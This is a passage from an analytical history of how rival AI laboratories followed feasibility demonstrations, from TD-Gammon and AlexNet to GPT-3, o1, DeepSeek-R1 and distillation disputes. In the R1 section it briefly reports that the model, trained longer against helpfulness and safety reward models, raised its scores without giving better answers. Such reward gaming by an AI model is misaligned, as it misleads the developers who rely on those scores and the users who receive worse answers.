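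Backgammon experts quickly adopted opening advice from the program TD-Gammon. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by leaving one piece exposed. In 1992 Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis favouring a different move. A few players won tournaments with the new move, and by 1995 nearly everyone chose it. Players could check the advice by having a computer play out each option thousands of times.

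AI researchers had less reason to follow, because backgammon suited the method unusually well and success there did not show where else it would work. The dice force a program into positions it would not otherwise explore, and they help even random games to finish. They also make the chance of winning change smoothly between similar positions. In chess and Go, a program playing itself may see only a narrow range of positions, and the value of a piece depends heavily on the pieces around it. Tesauro reported encouraging early attempts at both games, but in the 1990s no self-taught program came near the best human players in either.

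### Fast search beats the world champion

Chess was much more prominent in AI than backgammon. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) notes that computer scientists have compared chess to the fruit fly, the standard experimental animal in genetics, since the mid-1960s. The Computer History Museum attributes the appeal of such games to the AI pioneers' belief that logic and problem-solving are the core of intelligence.

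Most chess programs built on an idea that Claude Shannon published in 1950. In this method, called minimax, a program looks several moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. If every position has 35 legal moves, looking eight half-moves ahead means scoring $35^8$, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. With a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning, the program abandons a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined. *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence* credits the idea to John McCarthy in 1956. At best, pruning cuts the number of positions to about $2 \times 35^4$, or 3 million.

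In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second, using 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. At that speed, searching eight half-moves ahead would take about three hours without pruning and less than a fiftieth of a second with perfect pruning. With pruning, Deep Blue could therefore look much further ahead. Its team had also worked with grandmasters to improve how it scored positions.

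The match was a clear success, but it gave other AI researchers little to adopt. The basic method had been public for decades, and the specialised chips were no use for anything else. Work on computer chess had already concentrated on brute-force search in the 1970s. As this happened, AI researchers increasingly lost interest in the game, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page. McCarthy complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

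A second team to beat the world champion would also have gained little. Chess programs had been improving steadily for years, so Kasparov's defeat confirmed a trend more than it showed that something new was possible. The University of Alberta's *ComputerChess History* names Go as the next test case, because it has far more possible positions and did not seem to suit the search methods that worked in chess. If Deep Blue changed what researchers worked on, it did so partly by giving them a reason to stop working on chess.

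### The photograph contest of 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with the deep learning system now known as AlexNet. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture to detect the same pattern, such as an edge or a corner, wherever it appears. This helped with the problem that the perceptron had failed to solve. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, three further layers that combined their outputs, and about 60 million weights.

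The team trained the network on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Each unit passed on positive totals unchanged and replaced negative ones with zero, a simple rule that made training faster. During training, the program randomly switched off half the units in some layers, a technique called dropout, so that the network could not rely on memorising particular pictures. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games. They cost about 500 dollars each, so many university groups could afford to repeat the experiment.

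In the 2012 ImageNet contest, entrants had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. AlexNet's best entry missed it 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. That entry used additional ImageNet pictures, but the team's error rate without them was 16.4 per cent. With 100,000 test photographs, luck would normally shift an error rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The previous year's winner had an error rate of 25.8 per cent, 2.4 points lower than the winner before it.

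In 2013 the great majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, and the winning error fell to 11.7 per cent. In 2014 nearly every team used them, and the best error was 6.7 per cent. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, say that AlexNet triggered computer vision's turn to deep learning, but they assert this in a hand-picked list of influential papers and do not measure it. The contest entries are better evidence because the task stayed the same while the entrants' methods changed within a year.

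This changed the methods researchers used more than it drew new people to the problem, since many of these researchers were already working on image recognition. The Toronto team also published a full description of its method and released code, so the episode provides little evidence about how researchers respond when a demonstration shows that something is possible but the method isn't disclosed.

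### Why earlier networks had not had this effect

Neural networks had been useful long before 2012. In the 1990s banks used convolutional networks developed at Bell Laboratories to read handwritten cheques. But digits are small and simple, and other methods often did about as well on the modest datasets of the time. Dotan and Milli point out that even the four vision contests that deep learning won in 2011 and 2012 had not changed the field. Deep networks were also improving speech recognition in those years, and several large companies had begun using them for that purpose.

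AlexNet's success had plenty of precedent. Without it, another team would probably have won the ImageNet contest with a similar network within a few years, though nobody can calculate how many. The time AlexNet saved was likely short compared with the decades for which the basic ideas had existed.

Sara Hooker offers an explanation for those decades in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does only a few of the individual multiplications at a time, while a GPU does thousands. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released software that made GPUs much easier to use for work other than graphics. In 2012 a Google team trained a large network on 1,000 machines, and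 a year later researchers trained one of comparable size on three machines with GPUs.

Symbolic AI may have benefited from an earlier hardware advantage. Olazaran observes that its programs were well suited to digital computers, which became rapidly faster and cheaper from the mid-1960s. Perceptron-style machines stored their weights in analogue parts, which improved more slowly.

Hooker's argument is difficult to test, because every successful idea has to run on some machine. The best evidence would be an idea that failed on old hardware and then succeeded on new hardware with little change. Neural networks come close, since researchers had combined back-propagation with convolutional layers by 1989. But AlexNet also needed dropout and a huge set of labelled photographs, and GPUs had been fairly easy to program for five years before it won. Suitable hardware was necessary for the result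 but doesn't explain exactly when it came. The match between chips and methods also stopped being a matter of luck. By 2015 Google was using chips it had designed for neural networks, which gave it another reason to stay with those networks.

### What a shared test adds

AlexNet's lead was obvious partly because all the entrants were scored on the same test. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace this practice to the Common Task Framework, which IBM and the US defence research agency promoted in speech recognition and machine translation from the 1980s. Competitors work on the same task with the same public training data and submit their programs to a referee for scoring. This let researchers compare results every hour instead of twice a year. Face recognition had no such test until a government programme began in 1993, and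 before then nobody could make an informed comparison between programs.

No rival program had attempted Rosenblatt's task with the squares, so admirers and critics could interpret his 97 correct answers as they liked. With ImageNet, even researchers who disliked neural networks could see that one had made about 40 per cent fewer mistakes than the best alternative. ImageNet's size, which Dotan and Milli stress, also made the result harder to dismiss.

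A benchmark can also make a success look more general than it is. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite collection of pictures can represent visual understanding in general, and that benchmark builders often choose tasks because the data are easy to get. People have still cited ImageNet scores as evidence of progress towards general-purpose AI. On this view, researchers can rely on a benchmark to show which system performed best on it, but may be misled about what else that system can do.

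Deep Blue's score was as clear as any, but it didn't attract followers, so a clear score isn't enough. AlexNet differed because its method soon worked on other tasks. In late 2013 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted a network trained on ImageNet to locate objects in pictures, and improved the best result on an older benchmark by more than 30 per cent. This gave researchers with no interest in the ImageNet contest a reason to switch to the method.

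### Atari games and the sale of DeepMind

In December 2013 DeepMind, a small London company, presented a program that learned seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Its convolutional network estimated $Q(s,a)$, the future score to expect from taking action $a$ when the screen shows $s$. During training, the program moved each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

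where $r$ is the points just gained, $s'$ is the next screen, $a'$ is any action available there, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later points count for less. Like TD-Gammon, the program learned from the difference between successive estimates. It also stored past moments of play and relearned from them in random order, which made training more stable. Some of its actions were random, so it still explored without dice. Tesauro had suggested adding randomness of this sort to games that lack it.

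The program beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. DeepMind's paper noted that many people had come to see TD-Gammon as a special case after the disappointing attempts at chess and Go. Reviving that line of work so prominently took more than twenty years, better networks and faster hardware.

Google agreed to buy DeepMind, which had no product on sale, in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to more than $600 million. DeepMind's Atari paper had appeared only about five weeks earlier, so the paper alone is unlikely to have prompted the deal, although DeepMind could have shown buyers the work in private. Facebook had reportedly held talks with DeepMind in 2013. Google was already paying for this kind of expertise, having bought the Toronto team's start-up in March 2013, after AlexNet's win.

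### AlphaGo and China's "Sputnik moment"

DeepMind then turned to Go. Its program AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves, which it learned first from human games and then by playing itself, and another to estimate who would win. These networks guided a search through possible continuations. Roughly speaking, the search kept choosing the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\frac{P(a)}{1+N(a)},$$

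where $Q(a)$ is the move's average result so far, $P(a)$ is the probability that the first network gave it, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, and $c$ sets how much weight untested moves receive. AlphaGo thus combined the search that had served chess programs with the learned judgement of TD-Gammon.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result secret until January 2016. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Facebook researchers had published a Go program that combined a neural network with search in November 2015, before they could have known about AlphaGo. The two programs are a modest case of multiple discovery, since Facebook's was much weaker.

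Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers* (2018), comparing it to the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. In July 2017 the Chinese government had published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and two professors who had advised the government made the same comparison to The New York Times at the time. They were closer to the decisions than Lee, who also has an interest in a story of national mobilisation because he runs a fund that invests in Chinese AI companies.

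Chinese planning had nevertheless begun earlier. In July 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the government listed AI among eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy. On 16 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, the legislature approved a five-year plan that mentioned AI, and officials must have done most of the drafting before the match. In May 2016 four government bodies issued a three-year AI plan that aimed for a market worth around 100 billion yuan by 2018.

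The 2017 plan set targets of 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030. Reaching these figures from the 2016 target would require growth of a little over 20 per cent a year throughout, so the targets show no sudden jump in ambition between the two plans. The comparison is rough because the plans may not count the same activities, and the 2016 plan itself came two months after the match in Seoul.

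AlphaGo therefore can't have started China's interest in AI, but it may have made AI a higher priority there. AI went from one of eleven items in 2015 to the subject of its own national plan two years later. Chinese officials may also have been responding to the US government's strategy for AI research, published in October 2016.

### The cases side by side

In the table, the cost of following means the cost of trying a comparable method at the time.

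| Case | What it showed | How others could check | Cost of following | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | a machine could learn a simple visual distinction | published design, no shared test | moderate | perhaps a hundred groups, then decline by the mid-1960s |
| *Perceptrons*, 1969 | limits of single-layer networks | mathematical proof | none, since it advised against a method | little immediate change, but a harder return |
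| TD-Gammon, 1992 | self-play could produce near-champion backgammon | matches and computer analysis | low | new opening play, weak early results in chess and Go |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | fast search could beat the chess champion | public match | high | no new method, and more interest in Go |
| AlexNet, 2012 | a deep network could far outperform other methods on photographs | shared test and released code | low | most contest entrants switched within a year |
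| Atari player, 2013 | one network design could learn several games from the screen | published scores on standard games | moderate | renewed work on learning by trial and error |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | learned judgement and search could beat a top Go player | public match and published method | high | stronger rival Go programs, and probably a higher priority for AI in China |

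## How did rival laboratories respond to GPT-3 and to o1?

AlexNet's inventors published their method along with their result, but comparing two of OpenAI's language models helps to show how much rivals gain from each. OpenAI described how it had built GPT-3 when it announced the model in May 2020. In September 2024 it released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, but kept most of the method secret. It took about a year for another developer to announce a model comparable to GPT-3. Despite the secrecy, it took only about ten weeks for one to match the first version of o1 on contest mathematics.

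### What GPT-3 added to the scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, depends on its size. If data and compute do not hold the model back, the loss $L$ falls with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

$$L \propto N^{-0.076}.$$

A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has about 16 per cent less loss. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so the formula implies that GPT-3 would have about 30 per cent less loss. Anyone who trusted this scaling law could use it to predict that a much larger model would be better at guessing words, but not what else the model would be able to do.

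Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Until then, developers usually adapted a trained model to each new task by fine-tuning it, which meant adjusting its parameters on thousands of examples. The GPT-3 team left the parameters unchanged and put a few dozen examples of the task before the question. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model got 64.3 per cent right with no examples and 71.2 per cent with them, a record for models that could not look anything up. It still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and with judging whether one statement follows from another.

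GPT-2 had shown the same ability only weakly, answering 4 per cent of another set of factual questions correctly. Before the experiment, the team had thought it plausible that the ability would grow with size as the loss fell. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such capabilities came just from a bigger model and more data. The scaling law had predicted the improvement in loss, and GPT-3 showed that the improvement was worth the cost of training a larger model.

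The paper also disclosed much of the method, including the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for eight models, from 125 million parameters to the full 175 billion. OpenAI did not release the trained parameters or the training software. Rivals therefore learned of the result and most of the design at the same time, but would have had to write or find the software themselves.

### One analyst's estimate of the effect

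Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, is the most detailed attempt to measure what rivals did with this information. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and recorded who built each one, when, with how much compute and at what cost. He spent about 500 hours on the report and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

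Cottier first asked when people would have expected a model like GPT-3, judging by what they knew just before it appeared. He combined three answers. Extending the trends in training compute gave a date 25 months after the real one. Those trends describe typical models, though, and the largest models often used ten times as much compute as the trend. Allowing for this gave a date only two months after the real one. A researcher at another laboratory told him that GPT-3 had probably pushed others in this direction about a year early, which gave 12 months. He weighted the three by how much he trusted them:

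$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}.$$

Cottier's 90 per cent interval runs from 5 to 17 months. The result depends heavily on the first answer, which he thought was probably too late. The weighted average of the other two answers is about 5 months.

His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at Google and at DeepMind by about 6 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. (Google already owned DeepMind, but the two ran separate AI laboratories.) The estimate is below 11 months because both laboratories had been increasingly interested in language models since about 2018.

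The testimony behind this estimate is mixed. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, several months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, but said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". People usually understate what they owe to a competitor, so his admission deserves some weight. By contrast, Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. She said Google clearly had the resources to build such a model first, though she was unsure whether it would have been a priority.

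Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and that the benefits of scale were so predictable. They already had the engineers, data and computers. If he is right, GPT-3 is one of the better examples of Wiener's claim, because knowing that it worked mattered more to these two rivals than knowing how to build it. But OpenAI had also published the scaling laws four months earlier, and nobody can separate their effect from GPT-3's.

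These numbers are one person's judgement. Cottier says he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans, and that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He also could not tell whether any acceleration came from the paper, the publicity afterwards or gossip between laboratories before the announcement. The interval of 1 to 18 months includes both a negligible effect and, for such a fast-moving field, a very large one.

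### Why a copy took 23 months

Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was the first successful explicit replication of GPT-3. It came 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, and its accuracy was about 2 per cent lower on average across 14 benchmarks. Rivals caught up sooner than that gap suggests. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a larger and better model, in December 2020, seven months after the paper. Developers had little reason to make an exact copy, since a bigger model or one in another language would earn them more credit. Naver, a South Korean company, announced a largely Korean-language model in May 2021, and several others followed within a year.

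Compute was the main obstacle for everyone else. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about 12 million dollars on compute for GPT-3's final training run, and about 49 million including experiments and failed attempts. His estimates for Meta two years later are 1.7 million and 6 million, which puts Meta's total at roughly an eighth of OpenAI's. Some of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and some from public software and accumulated experience. A laboratory with no urgent need for the model therefore had a good reason to wait, whether or not it believed the model was feasible.

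EleutherAI, an independent research collective without much money, wanted to replicate GPT-3 but could not get enough chips, so it settled for a model with 20 billion parameters. By Cottier's estimates, copying OpenAI's published settings saved the project about a month, while the lack of ready-made training software delayed it by about two. Publishing all the settings of such a model saves a follower perhaps 8 per cent of the compute bill, which is useful but would not have been enough for EleutherAI to replicate GPT-3.

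Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that helped other labs follow it but weren't essential, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software. Donated compute mattered most to poor groups, whereas publicity could affect rich groups, which had everything else they needed. But his evidence about how publicity influenced their decisions is thin.

### People noticed when they could use it

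OpenAI deliberately kept the announcement of GPT-3 low-key, publishing the paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 per cent of their eventual peak for about six weeks. OpenAI had begun to give selected outsiders access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send text to the model and receive its replies. In July some of these users posted examples on Twitter. Searches rose to 36 per cent of the peak after 11 July and reached the peak between 19 and 25 July.

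Toby Shevlane, who studied how AI developers release their models, collected about 63,000 tweets from this period. Mentions of GPT-3 rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular tweets showed the model writing working code. Readers could grasp these demonstrations far more easily than the tables of scores in the GPT-3 paper.

The delay suggests that a feasibility demonstration has to be easy to understand before it can influence a wide audience. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's main competitors. Specialists at Google and DeepMind did not need Twitter to learn about the paper, and search statistics cannot show what they thought of it. The excitement may have reached them indirectly, through executives who had not read the paper. Cottier says he is very uncertain whether the publicity strongly influenced any particular leading developer.

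### Models that stayed secret for months

OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 around October 2019, seven months before it published the paper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published four months sooner, allowing about three months to test the model and write up the results. DeepMind took 12 months to publish Gopher and, by the same reasoning, could have published it nine months sooner. Safety concerns seem to have contributed to both delays. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that delaying the paper was "one of the things we could do" about the risks of much more capable AI, but that a few months did not really count.

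These delays provide a small natural experiment, because a result cannot inspire laboratories that haven't heard of it. While GPT-3 was secret, the largest comparable model announced elsewhere had 17 billion parameters, a tenth of its size. That fits Cottier's view that nobody else was about to release an equivalent. Seven months is a short window, though, and laboratories sometimes hear about each other's unpublished work. By contrast, several companies announced models on a similar scale to Gopher during 2021, before DeepMind disclosed it, so they did not need Gopher's example.

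Publication delays also distort outsiders' estimates of how quickly laboratories imitate each other. The GPT-3 and Gopher papers came out 19 months apart, but the models finished training about 14 months apart, and Gopher was ready seven months after DeepMind could first have read the GPT-3 paper.

### The result without the recipe

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, along with test scores and a general account of its approach. The company had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve the "chain of thought" that the model writes before its final answer. It also published graphs showing that accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose both with more of this training and with more computation per answer. The second effect is known as test-time scaling.

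OpenAI did not disclose o1's training algorithm, its training data, its size or how the rewards were calculated. It also showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Outsiders could see o1's answers but, apart from a few complete examples in the announcement, not the reasoning text they would have needed to imitate it closely.

So o1 both demonstrated feasibility and gave rivals a strong hint about the method. They knew that reinforcement learning and long chains of thought could work, but not which of many possible versions OpenAI had used. As one would expect, they tried a variety of methods. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) cites attempts that used tree search, which explores branching lines of reasoning somewhat as a chess program explores moves, and others in which several models worked together. It reports that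 none of the many attempts had openly reproduced clear test-time scaling.

Some companies got there quickly, though:

| Date | Model | Developer | Weeks after o1-preview | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 10 | use of the model, with its reasoning visible |
| late November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 11 | trained parameters, but no method |
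| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 14 | use of the model, with its reasoning visible |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 19 | trained parameters and a description of the method |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 19 | a description of the method |

In the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues collected, QwQ solved 50.0 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, against 44.6 per cent for o1-preview. DeepSeek had already announced a score of about 52.5 per cent for R1-Lite-Preview. The full o1 scored 74.4 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 79.8 per cent. Small differences mean little, because the contest has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Both o1-preview and o1 remained ahead of R1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, so the mathematics scores alone slightly overstate how far the followers had caught up.

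### Who had already started?

In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning algorithm that it had developed for mathematics and later used for R1. Google researchers published a study of test-time computation in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. Several laboratories were therefore already working on these methods before OpenAI showed what they could do together.

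The timing doesn't settle whether o1 set off the projects that produced its rivals. A laboratory that already had a good base model (one trained to predict text, with no further training) could have read OpenAI's announcement in September, dropped less promising ideas and produced a rival ten weeks later, in late November. DeepSeek has said that the main reinforcement learning run behind R1 took about 198 hours on 512 chips. News reports had also described a secret OpenAI reasoning project as early as November 2023, so rivals had heard of it before the announcement.

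o1 probably changed priorities mostly among people who were already working on the problem. At least among the large companies, it would then have affected how quickly and by what method they worked more than whether they entered the field. Start dates for the relevant training runs would test this, but the companies have not published them. R1 and Kimi k1.5 appeared at the same time, and both were trained with rewards for correct final answers and without tree search. The two companies may have discovered this approach independently, or OpenAI's hint may have led them both to it.

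Circumstances unrelated to o1 also contributed a lot to the followers' speed. In 2020 only a few laboratories were training very large language models. By 2024, after ChatGPT's commercial success, many had trained base models and could add reinforcement learning fairly cheaply. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at 294,000 dollars, excluding the base model and earlier experiments. A rival to GPT-3 needed millions of dollars of new computation. The comparison between the two OpenAI models therefore cannot show that secrecy makes no difference, because the later followers had much less left to build.

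### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, was an experiment to find out whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a base model to reason. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning first and its final answer in a fixed format.
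2. Simple rules gave each answer a reward for being correct and another for following the format. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, it ran a set of tests.
3. The algorithm compared each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group of 16 and calculated an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

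4. It then adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It limited the size of each change and penalised the model for drifting too far from a recent version of itself.

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, 4 are correct, and a correct answer earns one extra point. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, the group provides no reason to prefer any of them, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard. An older, widely used algorithm requires a second large model to predict how well each answer will do, but comparing answers within a group removes that need.

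DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, generating about 5.3 million answers in total. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The answers grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek gave it no examples of either. However, its original training text probably included plenty of worked solutions, so it did not learn to reason from nothing.

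R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English with Chinese, and it had little training in ordinary tasks such as writing. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages. It first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the model generate many solutions, kept only the correct ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these plus 200,000 examples of other tasks. The final stage was more reinforcement learning, partly with rewards from models that scored answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model tended to raise its scores without giving better answers.

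The scores show what each stage contributed. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general requests over a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024, per cent | AlpacaEval 2.0, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 after readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 after first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
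| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already had almost all of R1's ability at contest mathematics, and the elaborate later stages mainly made R1 pleasant and useful. The core method needed only a good base model, questions with checkable answers and a lot of computation, which was the valuable discovery for anyone trying to understand o1. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried tree search and a method that scored individual reasoning steps, without success. Laboratories seldom publish their failures, and these two would have saved other laboratories months of work on approaches that many of them were already trying.

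### What the disclosed method added

Replications began within days of R1's release. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) surveys them and compares 15 models that other groups trained by reinforcement learning. All 15 used rewards for correct answers, and most used DeepSeek's algorithm or a close variant. Before January, people trying to match o1 had used very different approaches. The survey covers only work inspired by R1, so it exaggerates how uniform the field had become, but these projects were still markedly faster and more numerous than those of the previous four months.

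DeepSeek withheld its training data and many of its settings, so the replicators had to find substitutes. They assembled public sets of checkable problems, ranging from about 1,000 problems to more than 700,000, and worked out which details of the algorithm mattered. Their success shows that they could replace what DeepSeek withheld. Knowing the general method seems to have helped outside researchers much more than knowing that some method existed, which they had known since September.

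Some of the replications cost very little. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists TinyZero, a University of California, Berkeley project that spent less than 30 dollars on computation. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and logic puzzles, and the model began to correct its own mistakes. A group in Hong Kong used 8,000 problems and a 7-billion-parameter model to get strong results on broader mathematics. Neither model came close to R1 overall, so the projects confirmed how the method worked but did not reproduce its full-scale performance.

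The replications were also cheap because somebody else had paid for the base model. Of the 15 models in the survey, 10 started directly from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family and 4 from models that had already been trained on R1's answers. Only one, from the electronics company Xiaomi, started from the developer's own base model. If nobody had released a strong base model, the published recipe would have helped far fewer people. R1's release also gave others both the method and the model itself, so we can't tell from the replications what effect the paper would have had alone.

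### Copying a model's answers

A group can also reproduce a capability through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another model that already has the capability. A developer sends the stronger model, or teacher, a large set of questions and fine-tunes the other model, or student, on its replies. Because the replies include worked reasoning as well as conclusions, the student does not have to discover good reasoning by trial and error.

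Muennighoff and colleagues trained a reasoning model with little data and computing time. They gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking produce reasoning and an answer for each. They then selected 1,000 questions that were difficult, varied and well presented, and fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 on Gemini's responses to them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, and then to 56.7 per cent with budget forcing, in which the software added the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning. This often led the model to recheck its work. Gemini itself scored 60.0 per cent. Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000, but training on 1,000 chosen at random was much worse.

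That project did not use R1's recipe. It depended on Google showing the model's reasoning, which OpenAI had refused to do with o1. Many R1 replications also depended on access to a model's reasoning. One group in Zhang and colleagues' survey fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 of R1's solutions and scored 73.0 per cent on the AIME, about the same as the 72.6 per cent DeepSeek had reached with 800,000 examples and a model of the same size.

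Distillation and a demonstration of feasibility can both lead a rival to match a capability soon after it first appears. Distillation, however, involves training on the leading model's answers, so it requires more than knowing that the model exists. Because those answers carry much of what the model learned, a developer can distil it without knowing how it works. A quick match is therefore weak evidence for Wiener's claim whenever the followers could query the leader's model.

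Distillation has also become a commercial and political dispute. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, against its terms of use, and it repeated the charge to a US House committee in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

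Outsiders cannot check these figures, and both American companies have an interest in portraying their rivals as copyists. That much data could plausibly improve particular skills, since 1,000 good examples visibly improved a model's mathematics, but DeepSeek's 150,000 would be a small part of what it takes to build a leading model. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in the training data for R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI models, but denies that the company deliberately included such material in the last phase of that training. Those pages could hardly have taught the base model o1's reasoning, which OpenAI hid from users, though they may have improved the model in other ways.

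### Two models within weeks of each other

Cases in which a rival matches a result too soon to have copied it help show how often rivals would have got there anyway. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded one such case. It measures how far a model can get without help through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Within weeks, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 attempts.

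With so few attempts, a difference of one success is no evidence that either model was better. OpenAI could hardly have seen the first result, planned a response, trained a new model and submitted it for testing in that time. It may have heard something earlier, but the simplest explanation is that both companies had spent years improving their models at programming and long tasks, and reached the same level at nearly the same time. If GPT-5.5 had come out eight months later, many people would probably have called it a response to Mythos Preview.

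This is a multiple discovery among the best-funded developers, whose models improve along similar lines and are evaluated on the same tests. The rivals of o1 may not have been equally independent, because o1 drew attention to a new way of using computation, whereas a familiar kind of model achieved a new score by finishing the simulation.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. A year earlier, Epoch had put the lag at about a year, but it used different measurements, so comparing the two estimates gives only a rough idea of how much the gap has narrowed. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to eight months.

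These figures help in judging how long a capability is likely to remain exclusive to the companies that first develop it, but they have weaknesses even for this purpose. A developer can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and a model that matches another's average score may be much worse at a particular task. The estimates also measure the delay from the date the leader releases its model, which may be months after training finished.

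They are a poor measure of how much a demonstration helped. The observed lag between two releases is

$$(s_F - s_L) + (d_F - d_L) + (w_F - w_L),$$

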